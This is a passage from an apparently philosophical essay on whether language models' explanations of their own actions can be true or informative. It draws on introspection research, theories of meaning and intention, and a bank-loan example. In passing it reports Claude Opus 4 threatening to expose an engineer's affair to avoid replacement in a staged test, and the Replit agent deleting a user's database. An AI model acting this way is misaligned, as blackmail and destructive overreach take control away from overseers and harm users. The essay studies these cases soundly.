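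The argument depends on whether its "if" clause is true. The activations behind an answer remain available while the context stays intact, and experiments are needed to show whether the model uses them. Sarkar also moves too quickly from what an explanation draws on to whether it is true. Someone who had read about biased lending could look at Maria's file and correctly guess that her postcode had counted against her, without access to the model's activations.

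He accepts that people's explanations of their own behaviour don't describe the underlying mechanism either, since they rarely mention neurons, and that they are still useful in everyday life. He notes that if an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, the user usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the network produced it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses this concession to object that people who ask why usually want reasons at the level of content, not a trace of the computation. A model can give such reasons because its original answer is in its context. According to the paper, such an explanation is correct if it is consistent with the structure of the domain, as any good explanation in arithmetic or medicine would be.

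The objection is right about what people usually want. Maria would have no use for a list of activations. The objection is also a complete reply when the asker cares only about the subject matter. A student who asks a model why it says a number is prime wants a proof, and a valid proof is a good answer however the model arrived at its claim.

But the paper's test of correctness is a test for justifications. The 45% figure passes because it is consistent with everything in the domain of lending, even though it wasn't why the model rejected Maria. Her job changes and her debts are both reasons at the level of content, but which one the model acted on depends on what happened when it made the decision. So a statement of a motivating reason doesn't have to mention the mechanism, but facts about the mechanism can make it false. People get their own motivating reasons wrong too, which only shows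 that the standard is hard to meet.

### Treating a model as a rational agent

A model can be wrong about its reason for acting only if it had one. When a boulder rolls downhill, its motion has causes but the boulder has no reasons. If language models are like boulders in this respect, every motivating reason they offer is false, and the honest reply would be to reject the question.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could find out whether a system has beliefs by seeing how well we can predict it from what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his view that any system whose behaviour this predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid crediting thermometers with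 beliefs, Dennett required that the strategy explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Language models meet this condition far more easily than thermometers do. Nobody can predict what a coding agent will do next by multiplying out its parameters, but we can often predict it by assuming that the agent is trying to get the tests to pass.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this and other theories of belief and desire to what they call language agents, which are language models inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. One of its agents had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

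On Dennett's view, this agent wanted to hold a party, because little else would explain so many conversations together. Dispositional theories imply the same. According to Robert Stalnaker, an agent desires something if it is inclined to do what would achieve that thing if its beliefs were true. Jerry Fodor's theory requires more, namely that beliefs and desires be internal states that have content and cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects. The agent's goals are sentences in a file, so they have content, and the program feeds them to the model for planning.

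Other theories of belief are less favourable. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in his account of belief, which would make an agent without experiences a borderline believer at best. Theories that define belief by its role in human psychology may exclude systems built very differently from humans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case is strongest for agents with written goals and memories, and a plain chatbot has much less of this structure.

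Written goals give someone asking a why question a text to compare the answer with, but they don't settle why the agent did any particular thing. The bank's model might have the 40% debt limit written into its instructions and still reject Maria without applying it. The intentional stance has a similar problem, because "it wanted to avoid risky incomes" and "it wanted to enforce the debt limit" both predict her rejection, and we need more cases to tell them apart.

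### Arguments that there are no reasons to report

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments that language models have no mental states. One, based on failures of robustness, is that if a model really had an ability, it would succeed at every task for which that ability was enough, so its failures should make us doubt that it has the ability.

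Their example is an old riddle. A father and son are in a car crash that kills the father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. But people make similar mistakes, and nobody concludes from them that people cannot reason. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

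The bank's model would fail a robustness test, because it counts job changes against Maria but not against someone in a wealthy district. It seems more accurate to say that the model had a reason and applied it unequally, as prejudiced loan officers do, than to say that it had only a bias. If the job changes had made no difference to any decision, they could not be called a reason.

The other strategy appeals to where the behaviour comes from. Some people argue that matrix multiplication or next-token prediction already explains a model's output, so beliefs and desires are superfluous. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without mental states is better. Explaining a person's action by their neurons does not usually compete with explaining it by what they wanted. And "it is just matrix multiplication" fits any output a model might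 produce, so it doesn't help predict which one the model will produce.

Another version of the objection is that models lack the kind of history that mental states require. Bender and her colleagues argued that generated text has no communicative intent behind it, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that models may have learned to represent what readers think, especially during later training on human preferences. They add that critics would have to show both that this didn't happen and that the missing history is necessary.

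They accept that the appeal to training is much stronger against reports of experience. Human writing is full of descriptions of feelings, which is enough to explain why a model trained on it would produce them. This objection gives us little reason to believe the Replit agent's remark that it had panicked, if the agent was reporting a feeling. But if "panicked" only meant that the agent had reacted to the empty queries by running commands without checking, the remark may have been correct.

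Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism. They think people's readiness to describe models in terms of beliefs and desires is evidence that models have them, though it can be overturned, and that such descriptions are legitimate where an undemanding account of these states fits the model. They are much more cautious about consciousness. This is a reasonable starting point, but even if a model can have reasons, it may not have had the one it gave, and showing that it did is harder.

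### Could a model mean to tell anyone its reasons?

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen leaves open whether models have intentions, but argues that they cannot have intentions about mental states, including the belief a speaker hopes to produce in a listener. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone.

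Church records from Murcia in Spain illustrate the problem. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain. The economists who studied the records think instead that long droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, the records show that

P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

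But it doesn't follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where do(prayer) means that someone steps in and makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. Both explanations fit the same correlation, so a system needs some causal assumptions to choose between them. Pearl holds that standard language models start with none.

Tiehen adds that understanding beliefs and desires means understanding what they cause, such as the actions they combine to produce. A system with no grasp of causes would therefore have no concept of belief. On an influential account of assertion, a speaker intends to make the listener believe something by getting the listener to recognise that intention. A model with no concept of belief couldn't intend this, so it couldn't assert anything. The bank's model might have rejected Maria for a reason, and might print a sentence that correctly states it, but it would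 not be telling her the reason.

The weakest step is the first, which Tiehen takes from Pearl and admits is disputed. Language models don't learn only from records of which events occurred together. Their training text is full of people's causal claims and descriptions of experiments, and an agent that runs commands and reads the results intervenes as well as observes. Tiehen would say that a model learns only how words such as "cause" and "pain" go together. But whether that is true depends on what the model builds internally from text, and Pearl's argument cannot settle that in advance.

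Tiehen also says what would count against his view. If models understood minds, he argues, they would lie, plead and threaten to get what they wanted, and he finds the evidence that they do "very underwhelming". More evidence has since appeared in a test that Anthropic described in 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails and often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if he went ahead with replacing it. The scenario was staged, but the threats are the kind of behaviour Tiehen proposed to look for.

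### A formal test of intention

One can also look for a model's intentions without asking it about them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it is to intend an outcome. Roughly, an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if some alternative action a′ would have been at least as good for the agent, had o been guaranteed anyway:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with o guaranteed

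In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose the payout is worth 50 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 50 − 20 = 30, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

- If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would give him 50. That is more than 30, so he intended to get the payout.
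- If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0. That is less than 30, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The definition requires the smallest sufficient set of outcomes, and the payout is sufficient by itself. The car is therefore not part of his plan, even though guaranteeing both outcomes together would also give him 50.

Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. A system intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome already been guaranteed. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. It urged the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this definition,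 GPT-4's original reply was intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and it kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

A third test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. An experimenter usually fixes an outcome for a language model by adding words to the prompt, and those words can also change how the model interprets the text or weighs its goals.

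The behavioural definition is also so broad that a thermostat would satisfy it, because a thermostat switches the boiler off when something else heats the room. Ward and colleagues say the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, and acknowledge that it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

One could test the bank's model by adding to Maria's file that a guarantor will repay the loan if she can't. If the model then approved the loan, that would be evidence that it had rejected her to avoid a default. Anscombe would call this a forward-looking motive, meaning an end the action serves. To learn whether her jobs or her debts made a default seem likely, one would have to change those facts too.

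### Standing by a reason

The philosopher Robert Brandom requires more of a reason than that the agent acted on it. In his account, giving a reason is a move in a social practice. Anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others may hold the speaker to what follows from it, including consequences the speaker never noticed. What follows depends on what else is accepted. "It's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry. Speakers also need to be entitled to their commitments. When a claim conflicts with something else they accept, they have to defend it, revise it or take it back.

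In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude replied that such companions can provide "genuine comfort" but also carry risks, and that regulation would be better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using harsher terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that these concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media rather than ban it.

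Finally, Muhammad asked Claude to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude admitted a "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said a ban would be easier to defend if the data showed severe and widespread harm. It never said its claim about comfort had been wrong. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what revising a view would involve without revising its own, and that such explanations are only "reason-shaped prose".

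One short conversation is weak evidence for this, and Claude may have been cautious because it had only the user's word for the studies. A careful person might also have said "if that is what the data show". Muhammad sees a different problem. By keeping the finding hypothetical, Claude could describe what would defeat its claim without ever having to give the claim up. That is a fair description of the exchange, but it would also fit many human experts speaking on a panel.

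Muhammad's better argument is that although people dodge too, others can remind them of what they said and expect them to act on it from then on. Claude will not carry a concession into its next conversation unless someone puts it in the context. This is a serious objection to treating a model as accountable for its reasons, but it doesn't bear on whether what the model says is true. A stranger on a train can truthfully explain why he left his job even if nobody can ever hold him to it.

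If the bank's model gives Maria's job changes as the reason she was denied a loan, that explanation may be true, even though only the bank can take responsibility for it. Once the bank adopts the explanation as its own, Maria can ask why another applicant with the same record got a loan, and the bank will owe her an answer.

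## Is understanding needed for an informative answer, and is it enough?

Suppose a language model understands nothing. Its answers to why questions are then worthless only if two other premises of the sceptical argument also hold: (2) anyone who does not understand a question can answer it truly only by luck, and (3) an answer that is true only by luck does not inform the listener. To test these premises, we need an exact account of what makes an answer informative.

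### What makes an answer informative

A model's answer is informative if the model is likelier to give it when it is true than when it is false:

P(answer | it is true) > P(answer | it is false)

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A bank's model has decided 200 loan applications, and the applicant's age affected the decision in 100 of them. Someone who picks one of these decisions at random, and knows nothing else about it, should think it 50% likely that age mattered. They then ask the model why it decided as it did. Suppose the model answers "I went by age" in 60% of the cases where age mattered and in 20% of the cases where it did not. Over all 200 cases it gives that answer 80 times, and 60 of those answers are true. Anyone who gets the answer should therefore raise their probability from 50% to 75%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

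(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If the model answers "I went by age" in 60% of both groups, half of those answers are true, so the listener's probability stays at 50%. This calculation requires only the starting probability and the two rates. It doesn't depend on understanding, so it works equally well for a person, a model or a dial.

An informative answer can still be probably false. If age had mattered in only 20 of the 200 cases, the same rates would produce 12 true answers citing age and 36 false ones. Hearing such an answer would raise the listener's probability that age mattered from 10% to 25%, so the answer would be informative but still probably false. An answer that leaves age out can be informative too. In the original example, the model gives such an answer in 40 of the cases where age mattered and 80 of the cases where it did not, so hearing one should lower the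 probability from 50% to 33%.

How much someone learns from an answer also depends on what they already know. Suppose age affected 80 of a model's 100 loan decisions about applicants over 60 and 20 of its 100 decisions about younger applicants. The model says "I went by age" about everyone over 60 and nobody else. A listener who hasn't seen the applicant's file should raise their estimate of the probability that age affected the decision from 50% to 80%. A loan officer who can see that the applicant is 67 was already at 80% and learns nothing. To inform the officer, the model would have to give this answer more often for applicants over 60 whose age affected the decision than for those whose age didn't.

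On this definition, premise (3) is correct if "true only by luck" means that the model would have been just as likely to give the answer had it been false. Premise (2) then amounts to the claim that the two rates must be equal for anyone who doesn't understand the question. They are equal for someone who knows no Hungarian and picks a reply at random when asked in Hungarian why the shop is shut. But if the owner has left him two cards in Hungarian and told him to hold up the blue one if the fridge has broken down and the red one if the baker hasn't come, the rates differ, and customers can learn from his card why the shop is shut even though he understands neither the question nor the cards.

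A botanist can learn from the width of a tree's rings which summers were dry, even though nobody wrote the rings. Premise (2) is therefore false as a general claim, even if the card example doesn't refute it because the owner understood the cards. An answer given without understanding still needs some other connection to the facts, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model's answers have one.

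### Testimony and indicators

When a colleague says that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, people usually believe it because they assume the colleague means it and vouches for it. This is learning from testimony. People can also treat words as an indicator, like a thermometer reading. If a man says "I have no accent" in a strong Glasgow accent, his testimony is false, but his words are still a good indicator of where he grew up.

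In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice drew a related distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. Spots on the skin mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense, and they still mean that if the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats. To mean something non-naturally, someone must have an intention that the audience is supposed to recognise, and Tiehen thinks models cannot have intentions of this kind.

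Grice also compared a photograph with a drawing. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else learns something whatever the person showing it intended, and he would learn as much if he found it on the pavement. He learns something from a drawing of the same scene only if he thinks the artist is trying to tell him something.

A self-explanation could work as a photograph does, even though it looks like a drawing because it is made of sentences. To be an indicator, it would only have to satisfy the inequality above, not Grice's stricter standard for natural meaning, which allows no exceptions. A doctor would still pay attention to spots that went with measles nine times out of ten.

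A person who gives testimony can clarify it, defend it and take the blame if it is false, whereas an indicator can be judged only by how closely it follows the facts. If Tiehen is right that models cannot assert things, or Muhammad is right that they cannot stand by what they say, people shouldn't take a model's word for why it acted, but they could still use its explanation as an indicator.

### If the words mean nothing

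The sceptic may answer that a meaningless string of words can't indicate anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' outputs are meaningless because words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning on a particular occasion, and models have no suitable intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to show that intentions matter. A woman called Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but she mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, although her words fit the object. They argue that the same marks and sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in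 the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Sita's intention need not be conscious, as long as her thought about the animal explains her choice of words.

They give several reasons to think that models lack even unconscious intentions. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only at the model's input. In later layers, attention adds information from the rest of the sentence, so the numbers differ between the two meanings. Another reason is that developers train models only to predict tokens, which is the redescription fallacy again. They also argue that any set of numbers can be interpreted in many ways. This argument doesn't depend on the details of how models work, so they have to explain why it doesn't also apply to the firing of neurons.

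Semantic externalists, who hold that things outside a speaker's mind fix what words refer to, object to the premise about intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Kripke's theory of reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the familiar reply that a speaker must at least intend to use a name as others do. Cappelen and Dever drop that requirement and say a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, if most of a model's information under the name "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, the model would be talking about the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

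Internalists such as Piantadosi and Hill instead explain a word's meaning by its role in reasoning. On this view, anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A from "A and B", means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, so the pattern alone is not enough for a word to express a thought.

These replies show that a causal chain or a pattern of inference may not be enough. They don't show that models have nothing more, and the weakest part of the overall argument is the claim that models lack intentions. But even if the whole argument succeeds, it does little to support a sceptic about self-explanations, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from chatbots' text. On their account, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and so give it "ersatz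 meaning". If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the reader assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, since the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and plainly false. The reader may then learn something about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how this can be knowledge if it isn't based on testimony.

Ersatz meaning cannot fully explain why a chatbot's answer is informative. In an example adapted from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawls across some sand and by chance leaves a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader can understand the trail as easily as a chatbot's reply, but it gives her no reason to check the window, because the ant would have left the same trail if there had been no bat. A chatbot, however, is much more likely to write that bats can fly than that hedgehogs can. Anyone who knows English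 can read a claim into either text, but the text is evidence for that claim only if its source is more likely to produce it when the claim is true. Similarly, if a model writes "I went by age" more often when age mattered than when it didn't, a reader can learn from that answer even if "age" means nothing in the model's output.

In an interview by Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, the philosopher Emma Borg takes the opposite view, that people should treat models' outputs as meaningful because they are well-formed sentences of a natural language. But Borg also thinks that a good conversational partner has to aim mostly at the truth, and that nobody can assume this of a system built to produce what is likely and convincing. Borg advises people to use models but check anything that matters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could give the same advice, so how far people should trust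 a model's words depends less than one might expect on whether the words have meaning.

Borg's work on meaning also shows why a true sentence can be a bad answer. In an example from Charles Travis, someone making tea asks whether there is any milk and hears that there is milk in the fridge, but the fridge contains only a small puddle of it. Borg holds that the sentence was literally true, although it misled the person who asked. If the bank's model tells Maria about the 40% debt limit, its answer is also true but misleading.

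### The missing track record

People trust thermometers because someone has checked them, for example in melting ice. But why-questions are often about a single event. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database once, and Lemkin had no list of earlier deletions with known causes to check its explanations against, so he had no equivalent of the 60% and the 20%. Even if the agent's answer was informative, he couldn't know that it was, and it is unclear how far it should have changed his mind.

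This is a serious objection to believing any particular self-explanation, but it doesn't show that indicators can't be informative about single events. This morning's temperature in a greenhouse is also a single event, and people trust the thermometer's reading because someone has tested readings of that kind. With why questions, it is harder to say which kind an answer belongs to. The agent's answer could be grouped with its explanations of deletions, its explanations of mistakes in general, or whatever it writes when an angry user accuses it of something. A model might explain its loan decisions well and its deletions badly, and its accuracy on either might change with the wording of the question or the next version of the model.

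To build up a record, someone also has to find out by other means why the model acted in each case. This is easier for models than for people, because nobody can return a person to an earlier situation with one fact changed. With a model, an experimenter who has the full context can restore it, remove the empty query results or repeat the order to freeze changes, and run the model a hundred times to see how often it still deletes the database.

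There can also be reasons to trust an instrument before anyone has tested it. An engineer who knows that mercury expands when heated has some reason to believe a new mercury thermometer. Similarly, evidence that a model's explanations draw on the activations behind its actions would support those explanations even without a long record. Some answers need little trust because they point to something the listener can check. If the agent had said it was following a comment in a setup file when it ran the command, Lemkin could have opened the file, but he had no such way to check "I panicked."

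### People who understand the question and still get it wrong

Evidence from people suggests that understanding a question about one's own conduct is not enough to answer it correctly. Adults understand questions like "Why did you choose that one?", but Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered a large body of evidence that adults often answer them wrongly.

In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have played a part, almost everyone denied it.

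In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the target answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

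Nisbett and Wilson also revisited an experiment that Norman Maier had published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Even when Maier kept asking how they had thought of the solution, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. A psychology professor instead described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

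Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. If someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there, they may simply have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies hadn't come. If this is right, outsiders should be able to guess the answers. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had students read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The files differed in five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The students rated her in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who hadn't read any file, guessed how such details would influence them. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

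| Rating | Students' reports and the real effects | Students' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The students correctly reported what had influenced their judgement of intelligence, but the outsiders also guessed correctly, and their guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Like the loan officer who can already see that the applicant is 67, the outsiders would have learned almost nothing from the students' reports, even the accurate ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation.

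These studies do not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes, although they admit they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. In the detergent study, 10% of students said "Tide" without the word pairs, so about half of those who said it after the word pairs would presumably have said it anyway, and some of them may really have been thinking of their mother's washing. Critics have also questioned the statistics in the job applicant study, and a reanalysis found signs that the students had some access to their own mental processes.

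*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes what people have inferred from the stockings experiment, arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper who said she liked the knit may have correctly reported what she was considering, while the position of the stockings influenced how she considered it. In Maria's loan case, her postcode likewise affected how the model read her job history. But the shopper's answer will still mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed her choice.

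Split-brain patients provide a more extreme example. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test in which a patient's left hemisphere was shown a picture of a bird's foot and the right hemisphere a snowstorm. The patient then pointed to a related picture with each hand. The right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and the left hand chose a shovel. Gazzaniga asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left hemisphere, which the patient relied on for speech, had received no information about the snow, but the patient immediately explained that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

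The patient understood the question. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) note that split-brain patients hold meaningful conversations and are "strangely normal" after the operation. But the patient lacked information, as Grok did when users asked about its suspension, and both gave a plausible story when "I don't know" would have been correct. Few people have had this operation, so the case shows only that someone can keep explaining fluently without the relevant information. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in an intact brain.

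Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to get ordinary people to give such explanations. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three trials, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected.

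Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. Including every suspicion they voiced afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. The detection rate was no higher when the two faces looked less alike. People who missed a switch then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. When asked, 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing thought they would notice such a trick.

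Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. After people chose a jam or tea, the researchers secretly swapped the contents of the containers, then asked them to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

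In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), the same group remarks that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet nobody was continuing its experiments. The stocking study shows that some shoppers must have been wrong, but not which ones. The group's own method, switching the photograph a participant had chosen, can identify particular explanations as false. When someone explains a choice of blonde hair by praising dark hair, that explanation is certainly false. Other explanations were certainly about the original choice. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. So some record of the real reason sometimes remains after the switch. But a listener could not have told the true explanations from the false ones by how sure people sounded, and the assured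 tone of Replit's agent can't show whether its explanation was true either.

Understanding a why question is therefore not enough to answer it correctly. The agent also needs information about what influenced the act, and has to base its answer on that information rather than on a more plausible story.

### Why people's answers often inform anyway

Despite all this, asking people why they did something is often a good way to find out. Borg defends the common-sense view that adults typically act for the reasons they have, using an example from Jerry Fodor. Someone calls to ask whether Borg will give a lecture, and Borg agrees to arrive on the 3 p.m. flight next Thursday. Because of that short call, two people turn up at the same airport at the same time. If one of them isn't there, the most likely explanation is a problem with the airline or the traffic. Borg adds that people who use rules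 of thumb still respond to evidence, but they take less of it into account.

Borg's example is about announcing a plan, while Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were explaining choices they had already made. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know their own plans better than observers do, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest several reasons why people's answers can be informative, and these reasons apply to language models to different degrees.

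One reason explanations of behavior can be accurate is that common beliefs about causes are often correct. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and know why. Professionals can often report how they reach decisions because someone taught them the rules. Stockbrokers, for example, learn how to weigh a company's earnings. Models are trained on a vast amount of text about why people do things, and a model with written rules in its context can quote them. But most of this text is about people. A small change of wording that no loan officer would care about may change a model's decision, and a model that looks for a reason that would be plausible for a person will then overlook the real one.

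Even an answer based entirely on common beliefs can inform someone who doesn't share them. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, an 18-year-old says that a loud band made a party better. A 40-year-old who would have hated the band could have guessed this too, but only if they knew what 18-year-olds like. Similarly, a model's explanation of a command may be useful to someone who can't read code, though a programmer could have worked it out from the command.

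People also have private information, such as what they were paying attention to, what they were trying to do, and how they have reacted in the past. Someone who has always hated being slapped on the back can explain their irritation better than a bystander could. The nearest equivalent for a model is its context, which may contain operator instructions and reasoning text that the user cannot see, as well as a long list of commands that the user hasn't read. This gives a model an advantage over many listeners, but not over an engineer who has the whole log. A model could give that engineer new information only if it had some access to its own activations. A LessWrong post, *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett & Wilson's control group* (2026), makes the same point about experiments. Predicting its own behaviour 70% of the time doesn't show that a model has special access to itself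 if a stranger who has read its transcripts also scores 70%.

The accuracy of an explanation can also depend on when it is given. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who modelled how people report on their thinking and used the model to work out when such reports are reliable. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, because people forget what they noticed. A language model can answer as well after a month as after a second if its context is intact. If the software has shortened the context, the model may have lost the line that explains what it did.

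Another reason is that people tend to act on what they have said. The host can rely on Borg's announcement partly because Borg will now make an effort to catch the flight. Someone who says they turned down an invitation because they don't work on Sundays has also given themselves a reason to turn down the next one. A model's statement can affect its later behaviour too, but only while the statement remains in the context, as Muhammad pointed out about Claude's concessions.

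Finally, friends learn over the years whose explanations to believe, but less reliably than people think, because they rarely find out for certain why someone acted. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress for his sleeplessness. If he sleeps soundly during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him. A language model is easier to check because developers can give the same model thousands of decisions to make, change one fact at a time, and count how often its explanations are right. The results apply to that version of the model, so the developers may have to repeat the tests when they replace it.

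## Can a model report what went on inside it?

A thermometer is informative because the temperature moves the mercury. A model's explanation of its behaviour could be informative in a similar way if whatever caused the behaviour also helped cause the explanation. According to the LessWrong post on chatbots' explanations, this can't happen, because the model receives only the text of the conversation each time the user writes.

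### Does the model have to replay its thoughts?

The activations behind the model's earlier words remain available as long as the context is intact, though the post is right about what the software sends. To save time, most software keeps some of these activations, storing a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for each token in each layer. When the model writes a later token, attention uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then takes in their values. The values come from partway through the earlier computation, so they can carry information that the words don't show.

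One of the post's readers raised a better argument for the sceptic, which is that a new pass may not leave enough layers. A layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. If the network computed something in its last few layers, just before it produced a word, only the last few layers can read it later, and few layers remain to turn it into an explanation.

This shows that a model can't rerun its whole computation inside a new one, but a report doesn't require that. Someone who ordered fish because of a nut allergy can say so without reliving the decision. They need only a trace of what decided it. Anything the network settled in its middle layers leaves a trace that later tokens can reach. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, quote a calculation by a writer known as Janus of how many routes such information could take. To get n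 tokens further along and m layers higher, it can move up or across at each step, so the number of routes is the number of ways to choose n steps out of m + n:

C(m + n, n)

Even with only ten tokens and ten layers, information can take 184,756 routes through the network. The network's design therefore allows a model to draw on its earlier states, but we can't tell from the number of routes whether its explanations actually draw on them.

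### The elephant poem and the temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this a lightweight definition because it doesn't require the model to be conscious or to observe its internal states directly. They apply it to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

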